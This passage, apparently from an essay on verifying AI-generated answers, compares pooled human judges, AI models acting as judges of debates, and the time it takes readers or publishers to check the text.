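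An institution can also pool several judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Using a less capable AI model as the judge would be cheaper but less dependable. When the models were assigned no beliefs in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

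Readers may not use a checking tool even when it is free. None of the people who used Gemini in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study tried its built-in function for double-checking answers. A publisher can check the text before anyone reads it. Spending 80 minutes on a summary that 10,000 people will read works out to about half a second per reader, though readers then have to trust that the publisher did the check. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so the checking time can't be spread across many people.
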